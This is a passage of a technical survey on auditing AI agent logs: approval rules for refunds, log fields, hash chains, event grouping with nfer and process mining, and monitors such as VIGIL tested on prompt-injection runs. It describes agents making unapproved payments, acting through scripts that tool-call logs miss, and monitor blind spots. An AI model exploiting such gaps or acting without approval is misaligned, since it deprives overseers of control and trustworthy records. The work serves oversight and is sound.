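Record 5 of the refund log shows that the agent asked for a payment, and record 8 shows that the payments service accepted one. Ferrando treats an attempt and its effect as separate observations, because a guard may reject the attempt or the receiving service may fail. An unapproved request that is rejected still violates a rule against unapproved requests, but a rule against unapproved refunds may still be satisfied. To check both rules, the auditor needs a record of each request and its outcome.

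The timeout leaves the verdict on A undecided until record 8, because the log is the same whether or not the payments service has already refunded the customer. Record 8 settles the verdict, since one unapproved refund is enough for a violation, but the number of payments is still unknown.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, would have high-risk systems record a payment twice. The software writes one record before the payment, with the decision to allow it, and another afterwards, with the result and a reference to the first. If the software crashes in between, the auditor can still see from the first record that a payment may have taken place. The format also has a "timeout" outcome for actions that exceed their time budget. This correctly records that the result is uncertain, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the payment went through.

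To resolve it, the auditor needs evidence from the payments service. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that every tool and service keep its own record of each request as it arrived, so that the auditor doesn't depend on the agent's report. If the shop also gave each intended refund a number and repeated that number on every retry, the auditor could tell from the service's records whether calls 5 and 7 produced one refund or two.

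### Where to record

The shop can record an agent's behaviour at several points, each giving a different view. The first two rows of the table refer to LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach external tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks.

| Point of recording | What the log can contain | What it lacks |
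|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as LangGraph | Steps of the workflow, calls to the tools it manages, model calls made through its own components | Model calls made by other means, actions of programs that a tool starts |
| Tool protocol, such as MCP | Tool calls, results and errors that pass through the protocol | Local tools, approvals given elsewhere |
| Agent protocol, such as A2A | Messages and tasks sent out, status reports and results returned | The other agent's internal steps |
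| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The purpose of an action, and usually the content of encrypted requests |
| Receiving service | Requests as they arrived, and their effects | The conversation that led to them |

Ferrando tested the effect of giving a monitor too narrow a view of the events. In a constructed workflow, an agent received approvals through a local tool in LangGraph and sent incident reports through MCP. Of its eight requests to send a report, two were legitimate. With events from both sources, the monitors allowed those two and blocked the other six. When the approval monitor received only MCP events, its input contained no approvals, and the system blocked the two legitimate reports as well. When it received all events without the incident identifier, it accepted an approval for one incident as approval for another, and one illegitimate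 report went out. The test is too small to show how often this would happen in practice, but it confirms that the missing field alone can reverse a verdict.

A log that records only tool calls also misses what an agent's scripts do. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and later runs it. The tool-call log shows that the script started, but not that it committed code to the project. The operating system registers the commit because it starts every program on the machine. The shop's agent could send a refund from a script in the same way, and an audit that looks for `http_post` calls would miss it.

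The operating system can't replace the other sources, though. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 policies in the instruction files of 64 software projects. By their classification, 45% concern events the operating system can check, 38% require looking inside files, and 17% concern only reasoning, communication or style. Language models did most of the classifying, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. Rules for a customer-service agent would probably depend on messages more often than rules for a programming agent.

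To check the refund rules, the shop needs at least the agent's messages and calls, the approval system's decisions, and the payments service's own list of refunds, all linked by a common identifier. The auditor can then also look for gaps. If a refund in the payments list has no matching call in the agent's log, either the log is incomplete or someone else issued the refund.

### An audit without approvals or times

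Kekatos and colleagues measured what formal rules can achieve on logs that weren't designed for them. They checked recorded runs from two public collections, STAC and AgentDojo, without rerunning any agents. STAC contains 483 attack chains. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the emails and other data they read. It includes both harmless and attacked runs, and labels each attacked run by whether the attack succeeded.

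They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain type of risky action. For destructive actions, the rule is `G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))`. A program classified calls by words in the tool's name, and recognised approvals the same way, from words such as "confirm", "approve" and "verify". The next table shows the results for AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with no defence in place.

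| Type of action | Typical words in the tool's name | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying data | delete, cancel, purge | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock, bypass | 0% | 0% |
| Moving money | send_money, transfer, payment | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | send_email, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Changing settings or devices | set_, execute, install | 16.2% | 6.5% |
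| At least one rule | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs. The 95% confidence interval for the share of harmless runs flagged is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%, because there were so few of them. Across the 22 models for which AgentDojo provides undefended runs, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

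On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 chains, or 71.8%. Kekatos and colleagues first ran the check with their own program, then repeated it with MonPoly, an established monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. MonPoly and two further monitors flagged the same 347 chains, so a programming error in the check is unlikely. All the monitors used the same typed events, however, so comparing their results can't reveal errors in how those events were produced. Most of the 136 missed chains end in actions outside the five types, such as changing a calendar.

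These figures are weak evidence for temporal rules because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The condition `O approved(a)` is always false in those runs, so every risky action violates its rule. A plain list of suspicious words would give the same verdicts. Only six of the STAC chains contain a call that the program recognises as an approval.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because the user had asked the agent to pay bills. In the travel tasks, where agents seldom send money or data, the rules flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. The corresponding figures were 63.9% and 15.4% for tasks in the messaging service Slack, and 62.9% and 21.7% for office tasks. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules like these can select runs for a person to review but shouldn't block actions.

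They also report that in 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. This figure overstates how much warning a live monitor would have given. The rules react to any payment or email, so the early alarm may have concerned a step that the user wanted.

A third collection, R-Judge, contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe records of agent behaviour. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the harm in R-Judge is in what the agent wrote, such as a leaked private detail or dangerous advice, and can't be detected from the name of a tool.

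### Errors in the word lists

The word lists also caused errors. The approval list at first contained "ack", meant to match tools that acknowledge something. It also matched "slack", so the program mistook 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` for approvals. Each of these calls switched off all five rules for the rest of its run. The word "authorize" matched `list_authorized_personnel`, which only retrieves a list, and "transaction" matched tools that display past payments.

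Kekatos and colleagues corrected the lists after seeing the first results and published both sets of figures. With the corrected lists, the share of successful attacks that were flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs that were flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. On the Slack tasks alone, the share of successful attacks that were flagged rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

The program's typing fully agreed with human-assigned labels for 47 of 54 tools. Across three alternative typings, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% on AgentDojo and from 61.7% to 73.1% on STAC. The rate for harmless runs on AgentDojo ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. The headline figures therefore depend partly on the word lists. An auditor who knows the tools in use can avoid most of these errors by listing each tool's type by hand.

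### Why the approvals are missing

Better log-reading software would not find the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. STAC averages 2.6 user messages per chain. Searching those messages for words of permission raises the number of chains with an approval from six to 39, but the approval comes before the harmful step in only three.

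For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, whose policies tell the agent to ask the user before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave permission in words before the change. No tool had a name suggesting approval, so a search of tool names alone would have found no approvals here either.

For the shop, this means that adding an approval field to the log is useless unless the agent's workflow stops and asks a supervisor.

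### What each additional field contributes

Some runs contain enough detail for more precise rules. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. A log that records only the names of the calls is identical for both runs, so by Ferrando's condition it can't support a rule that separates them.

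Their improved payment rule is `G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))`. It fires only if the payee *p* has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. A similar rule for emails fires if the recipient has not appeared in the user's contacts or a comparable field. The figures below are for one rule on one group of tasks, so they differ from those for all five rules together.

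| Tasks | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office | Any sending of data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The banking percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, in which the general rule raised 11 false alarms and the payee rule raised 6. The evidence is much stronger when the runs of all models are combined. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms among 700 harmless banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 among 1,376 harmless office runs. Neither rule can add a false alarm, because each fires only when the general rule does. However, both detect a smaller share of attacks than the general rule, and the drop is noticeable in banking.

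Kekatos and colleagues masked the fields of the banking runs and restored them one level at a time to see how useful each field was.

| The log contains | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Only the type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also a reliable source for the recipient's details | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also approval identifiers | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested |
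| Also times and states | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested |

A reliable source does not change these figures, but it matters because an attacker who can write into material that the log stores can falsify where a recipient's details appear to come from. The last two levels can't be tested because the 1,545 banking runs contain no approvals or timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to demonstrate rules with time limits. In one of them, MonPoly accepts a data export made 12 hours after consent and reports a violation for one made 48 hours after consent. This shows that the logic can express such limits, but not how often agents break them.

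### Twelve fields for every event

Kekatos and colleagues use these gaps to derive a minimum list of twelve fields for each event. For the refund of order 512, the fields would contain roughly the following.

| Fields | Content for the refund |
|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | The time of the refund and the session it belongs to |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | The shop's agent, `http_post`, refund |
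| `object`, `recipient` | Order 512, the customer's account |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | The account details came from the shop's order system, which the shop trusts |
| `approval_id` | The number of the supervisor's approval, or nothing |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | Order 512 was "paid" and is now "refunded" |

In the public collections, every run records tools and actions, but only some record objects and recipients. None record the other fields that the more demanding rules need, including real times, approval identifiers and states. Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording these fields adds little overhead, because the software already has the information when it makes the call.

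With these fields, the auditor could match an approval to its refund and use the state of the order to find out what happened during the timeout. But the list has no field for the amount, so an unapproved refund of 90 euros looks the same as one of 140 euros, although A permits the first and forbids the second. The shop would have to add one or include the amount in the two state fields. For B and C, it would also need the text of the messages. The twelve fields are a good starting point, but the shop should still test them against each of its rules.

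### Protecting the log against changes

If someone could alter the log after the run, a verdict based on it would be worth little. A common protection is a *hash chain*. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint of a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different fingerprint. In Sharif's format, each record contains the fingerprint of the record before it:

previous_hash(N) = SHA-256(record N−1)

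If someone later changes record 4 of the refund log, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in record 5. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later fingerprints, so Sharif recommends storing the session's final fingerprint in a separate system. Records can also carry digital signatures. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records in a *transparency log*. Its operators can add entries, but nobody can remove them unnoticed, and the log issues a receipt for each entry.

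None of this proves that a record was true when the software wrote it. The agent's claim in record 4 that a supervisor had approved the refund would pass every check of the chain.

A chain can also be intact but incomplete, because an unrecorded action leaves no break. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system, developed at the company AlphaBitCore, that issues a certificate for runs whose records pass a set of checks. The guarantee rests on the explicit assumption that every lasting change has a record. The system supports this assumption by giving only one component the credentials to make changes. In the shop, `http_post` would lose access to the payments service, and every refund would go through a gateway that records the request before forwarding it.

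Who writes the log matters for the same reason. Sharif allows agents to write their own records in simple deployments but considers them weaker evidence, because an agent could omit or alter them. For deployments with stronger requirements, the draft recommends a separate component with its own signing key. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

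### Identity and delegation

Rule A contains the condition `supervisor(s)`, so the log must identify who gave the approval and, because people change jobs, show that this person was a supervisor at the time. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a type of record for every change in permissions, including when a permission begins, narrows, ends or is withdrawn. The auditor can work out who was allowed to do what at the moment of the refund by reading these records in order.

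Their design has three other types of record. Interaction records contain what users and agents said to each other, including approvals and refusals. Action records describe calls to tools and services. Delegation records show which agent gave a task to another, with what powers and until when. Each record carries a common identifier for the run and refers to the event that led to it.

If the shop's agent handed refunds to a second agent, the payments service would record only the second one. If each record also included the delegation chain, such as "customer-service agent, refund agent", the auditor could trace the payment back to the original complaint and see whether the first agent was allowed to delegate refunds.

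### Privacy and deletion

A log that serves every possible audit would keep customers' messages, addresses and account numbers for years. Sharif's draft instead forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit records. The record of a tool call contains the tool's name and a fingerprint of its arguments.

This would make rule A very hard to check, because a monitor can't read 140 euros from a fingerprint. It could at most guess the complete arguments, compute their fingerprint and compare. Ferrando's condition can still hold, since different amounts produce different fingerprints, but it only concerns whether the information is there. To check the rule, the auditor would therefore need the original data, which the draft permits in a separate store with restricted access.

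The shop could also compute the necessary facts before removing the data. The record could show that the refund exceeded 100 euros and that the approval matched the order, without containing the account number or the message. The shop would then have to trust the program that computed these facts, and it couldn't apply a new threshold of 50 euros to old sessions.

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases. When a record is erased, Sharif's format replaces it with a *tombstone*, which keeps the record's identifier, its time and the fingerprint of the original. The rest of the chain can still be verified, but the facts in the record are lost. If they included an approval, the auditor should report the rule as undecided rather than violated. The auditor should also count tombstones, since deletion could hide a breach.

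Even fingerprints and identifiers reveal some information. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that a transparency log's receipt shows when an interaction took place, and that a shared identifier lets others follow a user across services. They suggest using different identifiers for different services where nobody needs to connect the user's activity across them.

### Standards and law

No established standard yet covers all of this. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has naming conventions for calls to models and tools, which help one program read logs from several frameworks. Rhodes and Kang group it with systems that observe execution for debugging rather than for checking authorisation. Kuehlewind and Birkholz make a similar point about an existing web standard for linking records across services, and propose extending it to cover identity, delegation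 and permissions.

Their architecture and Sharif's format are both Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Both are individual proposals and expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. A shop can borrow ideas from them, but a supplier's compliance with either draft would not count as compliance with an IETF standard.

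Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems covered by Annex III, such as some used for recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with the products in Annex I. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026, the date before the postponement. An agent that only handles refunds for an online shop would probably not count as high-risk.

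Article 12 states the purposes of logging and leaves others to choose the fields. The logs must cover events relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and for monitoring its operation, according to the text in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Sharif's draft describes the same paragraph as requiring conformity with recognised standards, but the text contains no such requirement. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI systems work together, logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to comply, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight. Courts and regulators have yet to settle how much detail the article requires. The law does not mention the shop's 100-euro threshold, so a log could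 satisfy Article 12 and still lack the record of approval that rule A needs.

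## Grouping raw records into events

A log can contain all the facts needed to check a rule without recording the events that the rule mentions. Requirement A concerns refunds, but records 5 to 8 of the refund log show two calls to `http_post`, a timeout and an OK. A human auditor combined these four records into one refund of 140 euros. Auditing thousands of sessions requires a program that does the same.

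### Why the mapping is many-to-many

An event can span several records, as the refund does, and one record can also cover several actions. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that called a script named `secure_archive.py`. The log has one record for this call, but the script took two actions. It wrote an unencrypted ZIP archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the policy required an integrity check in between.

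Records of the same type can also belong to different events. *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where staff may take a blood sample during preparation, hospitalisation or pre-surgery. The record of the sample doesn't show which stage it belongs to. Similarly, the shop's agent could use `http_post` to pay a refund, book a courier or send a newsletter.

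The program therefore has to decide which type of event each record belongs to, and which particular event of that type. The type is easy to identify for the calls in records 5 and 7, since both are requests for the payments service to return money. Deciding whether they belong to the same refund is much harder. Fazzinga and colleagues describe two common shortcuts. The first treats neighbouring records of the same type as a single event, which gives one refund here, and the second treats every record as a separate event, which gives two. Neither shortcut uses information about what the payments service did with the requests.

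### Lookup tables

If the auditor knows the agent's tools, a lookup table can convert each call into a typed event based on the tool's name and arguments. The shop's table might look like this.

| Tool | Condition on the arguments | Event type |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | None | Order lookup |
| `http_post` | Address of the payments service, negative amount | Refund request |
| `http_post` | Address of the payments service, positive amount | Charge request |
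| `http_post` | Any other address | Data sent to another service |
| Any other tool | None | Unclassified |

For each call, the program finds the first matching row and outputs an event of that row's type, with the amount and any other useful arguments. The last row keeps unfamiliar calls in the trace so the auditor can see them.

Li and colleagues use such a catalogue for common shell and developer commands. Their program also analyses Python, shell and JavaScript scripts to recover the arguments. Without argument extraction, their system found 63.9% of violating runs instead of 95.8%, and flagged 16.2% of harmless runs instead of 10.0%. A table that matches only words in tool names is prone to the errors that Kekatos and colleagues found in their AgentDojo replay.

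The table typically fails when it doesn't cover a tool or when a software update has changed a tool's arguments. Even a perfect table handles only one call at a time, so it turns records 5 and 7 into two refund requests and doesn't show whether they make up one refund.

### Interval rules

The auditor can write patterns by hand to combine typed events. One language for this is nfer, which researchers developed with scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to analyse telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends back. *The Complexity of Data-Free Nfer* (Kauffman, Larsen and Zimmermann, 2024) describes an early use on the Curiosity rover. When higher-priority tasks delayed the rover's radio process, harmless events appeared in the log as warnings. Engineers had filtered these out with a Python script that was slow, error-prone and hard to maintain. Five nfer rules were enough to find the conditions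 that produced these warnings and mark them as OK.

The basic unit in nfer is an *interval*, written (η, s, e, M), where η is a label, *s* and *e* are the start and end times, and *M* holds data such as an amount. A record at time *t* becomes an interval that starts and ends at *t*. Kauffman and Zimmermann (2022), in *The Complexity of Evaluating nfer*, give the form of a rule:

η ← η₁ ⊕ η₂ where Φ map Ψ

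The program looks for an interval labelled η₁ and another labelled η₂ that stand in the time relation ⊕ and whose data meet the condition Φ. For each such pair, it adds a new interval labelled η, whose data Ψ determines. There are eight time relations. In the table, the rule is A ← B ⊕ C.

| Relation | Condition | Time covered by A |
|---|---|---|
| before | B ends before C starts | Start of B to end of C |
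| meet | B ends exactly when C starts | Start of B to end of C |
| during | B lies within C | The whole of C |
| coincide | B and C start and end together | The same period |
| start | B and C start together | Until the later end |
| finish | B and C end together | From the earlier start |
| overlap | B and C share some time | From the earlier start to the later end |
| slice | B and C share some time | Only the time they share |

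Another kind of rule uses `unless` to require that a particular event be absent. For example, `A ← B unless after C` copies B as A only if no C ended before B started.

### A rule for records 5 to 8

Suppose the lookup table has already assigned a type to each call, each result includes the number of its call, and the record numbers serve as times. Five rules can then produce the refund event. Each rule copies the amount into the interval it creates, and the last also copies the order number.

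1. `failed ← request before timeout`, where both have the same call number
2. `accepted ← request before ok`, where both have the same call number
3. `payout ← failed before accepted`, where both have the same amount and account
4. `payout ← accepted unless after failed`
5. `refund_issued ← order_lookup before payout`, where the order's price equals the amount

Rule 4 covers payments that succeed at the first attempt. Rule 5 supplies the order number, which is missing from the payment call.

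| Rule | Interval added | Records covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed request, 140 euros | 5–6 |
| 2 | Accepted request, 140 euros | 7–8 |
| 3 | Payout, 140 euros | 5–8 |
| 4 | None, because a failed request came earlier | None |
| 5 | Refund issued, order 512, 140 euros | 2–8 |

The final interval starts at record 2 because nfer takes the start time from the order lookup. When the monitor checks rule A, it should use the end of the interval, when the payments service accepted the refund, as the refund's time. Otherwise it would report a violation even if a supervisor had approved the refund between the lookup and the payment.

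These rules work for the refund session but would fail in others. If the agent had first tried and failed to refund a different order, rule 4 would suppress the next successful payout, so in longer sessions rule 4 also has to compare the payments. If the request for order 512 had timed out twice before succeeding, rule 3 would pair each failed request with the same acceptance and create two payouts. The program never removes an interval, so the auditor should count the acceptances instead of the intervals. Rule 5 misses any partial refund, because the amount differs from the price. Hand-written patterns typically fail on variants their writer didn't foresee.

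### How rules feed on one another

In the refund example, rule 3 uses the output of rules 1 and 2, and rule 5 uses the output of rules 3 and 4. The program applies the list repeatedly until no rule adds anything new. Rules can also form a cycle, as in Kauffman and colleagues' pair `c ← a meet b` and `a ← c meet b`. Starting from an *a* at 0–1 and a *b* at each of 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, the program adds a *c* at 0–2, then an *a* at 0–3, then a *c* at 0–4. A shop could use a cycle to join any number of retries into one chain.

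Cycles can cause errors when combined with `unless`. Suppose the same list contains the rule `b ← d unless follow c`, which copies a *d* as *b* only if no *c* ends exactly when the *d* starts. If there is a *d* at 4–5 and the program applies this rule after the first pass, it finds no *c* ending at 4 and adds a *b*. The program later adds a *c* at 0–4, which means it should not have added the *b*. nfer therefore doesn't allow `unless` rules inside a cycle, and the program applies each `unless` rule only after finishing the rules it depends on.

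Kauffman and Zimmermann analysed how hard it is to determine whether a set of rules produces a particular interval from a log. The difficulty depends on whether the rules contain cycles and whether the numbers in the data have an upper limit. The first four rows below concern rules without `unless`.

| Restriction | Worst case |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| No cycles | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Limited numbers | EXPTIME-complete |
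| No cycles and limited numbers | PSPACE-complete |
| Limited numbers and minimality | Polynomial time |
| No data at all | Polynomial time |

*Undecidable* means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. Kauffman and Zimmermann prove undecidability by showing that nfer rules can simulate a simple general-purpose computer, so predicting their output is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop. The next three classes are decidable, but the known methods may need exponential time or more. *Polynomial time* means that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the log and the rules. *Minimality* is an optional restriction on the intervals that nfer keeps. Kauffman and Zimmermann say that nfer is most commonly run with minimality and limited numbers. The result for rules without data comes from Kauffman and colleagues.

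Calculations are the danger, as one of the examples shows. Each rule in a list squares the number that the previous rule produced, and ten such rules turn 2 into a number with 309 digits. The refund rules avoid this because they copy amounts without calculating anything, and they contain no cycle, so the program always finishes. In practice nfer seems fast. Its developers cite several comparisons with other tools, and nfer was quicker in all of them.

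Kauffman and colleagues also studied whether any log could make a set of rules produce a given event. An auditor can use this check to find rules that can never match. For example, `overlap` requires at least one interval to have a duration, and raw records have none, so a rule that looks for a raw timeout record overlapping a raw request record can't match anything. The check takes polynomial time for rules without data or `unless`, but it is undecidable for rules with both `unless` and cycles, even without data.

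### Complex event processing

Many firms already run *complex event processing* (CEP) software, which derives high-level events from a live stream of low-level ones. An engineer writes queries, usually in a notation similar to the database language SQL. The software tests each arriving event against the queries and emits a new event for each match. Kauffman and colleagues mention Siddhi, an open-source system that Uber, eBay and PayPal use for tasks such as fraud analysis and policy enforcement.

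nfer's developers describe complex event processing (CEP) rules as more general than nfer rules, but longer and slower. They report one experiment in which nfer ran more than 30 times faster than Siddhi, a CEP engine. They aren't neutral, and speed matters less when auditing finished sessions. A shop that already uses CEP to detect fraud could probably reuse its definition of a refund in the audit, but any mistakes in how that definition handles retries would carry over.

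### Learning the groups from examples

Process mining uses an organisation's event logs to reconstruct how the organisation works. Researchers group records mainly to make the resulting diagrams readable, because diagrams of raw records tend to have too many tangled arrows to follow. A diagram can still be useful with some grouping errors, but a single wrong event can reverse the verdict of an audit.

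If someone has labelled some of the traces by hand, a program can learn to label the rest. Tax and Sidorova (2016), in *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques*, used a smart home as one test case. Opening the cupboard for dishes and cups may be part of taking medicine or of eating, and the neighbouring records help to show which. The input consists of labelled and unlabelled traces, and the output is a shorter trace of high-level events. The procedure has four steps:

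1. Describe each record by features, such as the names of the preceding records and the time of day.
2. Train a statistical model, called a *conditional random field*, on the labelled traces.
3. Use the model to predict a label for each record in the other traces.
4. Merge neighbouring records with the same label into one event with a start and an end.

The model assigns a probability to a whole sequence of labels *y*, given the records *x*:

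p(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) · exp(Σₜ Σₖ λₖ fₖ(t, yₜ₋₁, yₜ, x))

Here *t* runs over the records, the functions fₖ compute the features, and the weights λₖ come from training. Z(x) scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Each term includes the previous label yₜ₋₁, so each label depends on the one before it.

Tax and Sidorova measured similarity to the correct trace as one minus the number of edits needed to correct the predicted trace, divided by the length of the longer trace. The average was 0.70 in the smart home and 0.97 on an artificial log from a photocopier. A value of 0.70 means about three corrections for every ten events, which is too many for an audit. Even with perfect labels, step 4 would merge two refunds if one directly followed the other. The shop would also have to label many sessions by hand, and few of these examples would be the unusual sessions an auditor most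 wants to find.

### Grouping by pauses

*From Low-Level Events to Activities* (De Leoni and Dundar, 2019) presents a method that needs only timestamps and a time threshold. The program starts a new session wherever the gap between two records reaches the threshold. It then counts how often each type of record occurs in a session, or measures how long each takes, and groups sessions with similar values into clusters. An analyst names each cluster after its dominant records. The program then replaces each session with a start event and an end event named after its cluster.

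They tested the method on 335,655 records from 2,624 visitors to a Dutch website for job seekers, using the site's own 15-minute timeout as the threshold. One of their clustering methods, DBSCAN, leaves unusual sessions unassigned. They measured the fitness of the resulting process diagrams, which is how well a diagram accounts for recorded behaviour, here in traces held back for testing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fitness was 0.63 when they added each unassigned session to the nearest cluster and 0.28 when they dropped those sessions.

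De Leoni and Dundar accept that the method loses information in exchange for a clearer overview. That loss would make rule A impossible to check, because the whole refund session could become a single event named "complaint". Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the wait for the payments service might be the longest pause in the session, and the program would then split the refund between records 5 and 6. The method could still give the shop an overview of its agents' work before anyone writes rules for it.

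### Grouping with a model of the process

Other process-mining methods rely on an expert's knowledge. One, by Thomas Baier and colleagues, starts from process documentation. It compares the descriptions of activities with those of record types to propose mappings between them, then discards any that conflict with known constraints on order. The expert resolves the remaining ambiguities and specifies how to recognise where an activity begins or ends.

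The method of Felix Mannhardt and colleagues requires more preparation. An expert draws a small model of the records each activity produces, and another model of how the activities follow one another. The program combines these models and looks for the path through them that best fits the trace. Fazzinga and colleagues point out that this works only if the expert can model the process accurately and the best-fitting path is what really happened.

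Their hospital example shows how constraints help choose between interpretations. The trace contains six records: contacting the patient, gathering data, taking a blood sample, measuring blood pressure, measuring temperature and inserting a cannula. The first two belong to preparation, and the cannula belongs to pre-surgery. In both interpretations they discuss, the blood sample and blood pressure belong to hospitalisation, but the temperature belongs to hospitalisation in one and pre-surgery in the other. One constraint requires pre-surgery to begin within three steps of the end of preparation. If the temperature belonged to hospitalisation, pre-surgery would begin four steps after preparation ended, so the program assigns the temperature to pre-surgery.

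This would be a serious error in an audit of that same three-step limit, because the program would have chosen its interpretation of the records based on the assumption that the hospital kept to the limit. An auditor should therefore group records using a process model that contains only facts about how the systems work, such as that a response follows its request, and none of the requirements under audit.

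### VIGIL: one typed event for each call

Li and colleagues avoid much of the uncertainty by grouping very little. They built VIGIL to check how agents use *skills*, reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. It can block a call before it takes effect, but the same check also works on a recorded run. It has four steps:

1. **Events.** The program turns each call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened version of the output. A file read becomes the same type of event whether the agent used a shell command or a special tool.
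2. **Vocabulary and facts.** The program collects all the actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. It records every field of every event, and the order of events, as facts. Anything that isn't among these facts counts as false.
3. **Rules.** A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the written policy into rules that use only this vocabulary. Ordinary code rejects any rule that refers to something else and reports it as unsupported.
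4. **Check.** A solver called Z3 tests whether the facts and the rule can be true together. If they can't, the run violates the rule.

The rules use the familiar absence, precedence and response forms, plus three others. One requires a response within a fixed number of events, one checks only the final state of something the agent delivers, and one forbids an action after a trigger until another event resolves the trigger. Variables link events that involve the same value.

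In an example from a driving system, an agent estimates how a car's camera moved and stores the result as M. It must validate M before using it to process an image. The agent produces M in event 3 and uses it in event 5, but validates only the final output. For event 5, the rule becomes:

uses(e₅, M) → there is an earlier event e′ with validates(e′, M)

The facts include event 5's use of M but contain no earlier validation of M, so the solver finds a contradiction. It returns a smallest set of conditions that conflict with the facts. Each condition is labelled with the event it applies to, so the auditor can identify event 5 as the witness.

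VIGIL would group records 5 and 6 of the refund log into one event with the status "error", and records 7 and 8 into another with the status "success". A rule about successful refund requests would then count one refund, but the timeout would remain unresolved.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which violated a policy. They compared it with an LLM judge and with AgentSpec and Progent, which decide on each call as the agent proposes it.

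| System | Violating runs found (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| LLM judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The two guards were at a disadvantage because many of these violations depend on earlier events, which their rules could only approximate. On runs from AgentDojo, where a single call often reveals the violation, VIGIL's lead over the LLM judge almost disappeared. VIGIL found 298 violating runs with 35 false alarms, and the judge found 297 with 34. In a further 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alarms. Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them but don't report how many violations VIGIL missed.

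The average check took 4.4 seconds, including about 4 seconds to translate the policy. VIGIL translates the policy using the vocabulary of each run, so two sessions could get slightly different rules. For a repeatable audit, it would be better to translate the policy once, have a person review the rules, and then use the same rules for every session. Li and colleagues suggest storing translated policies for reuse, though mainly to save time.

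### When absence counts as evidence

Under the *closed-world assumption*, a program treats anything outside its list of facts as false. A monitor needs something like this assumption to check rule A, because a violation is a refund without an approval. The assumption is safe only if the trace contains every event of the relevant type. If an approval is missing from the trace, the monitor can report a violation that didn't happen, and if a refund is missing, it can miss a real one.

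| Missing event | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | A script deletes an order | Missed violation |
| Action that needs a prerequisite | A script issues an unapproved refund | Missed violation |
| Prerequisite | A supervisor approves by telephone | False alarm |
| Required response | The agent confirms the refund through an unlogged channel | False alarm |

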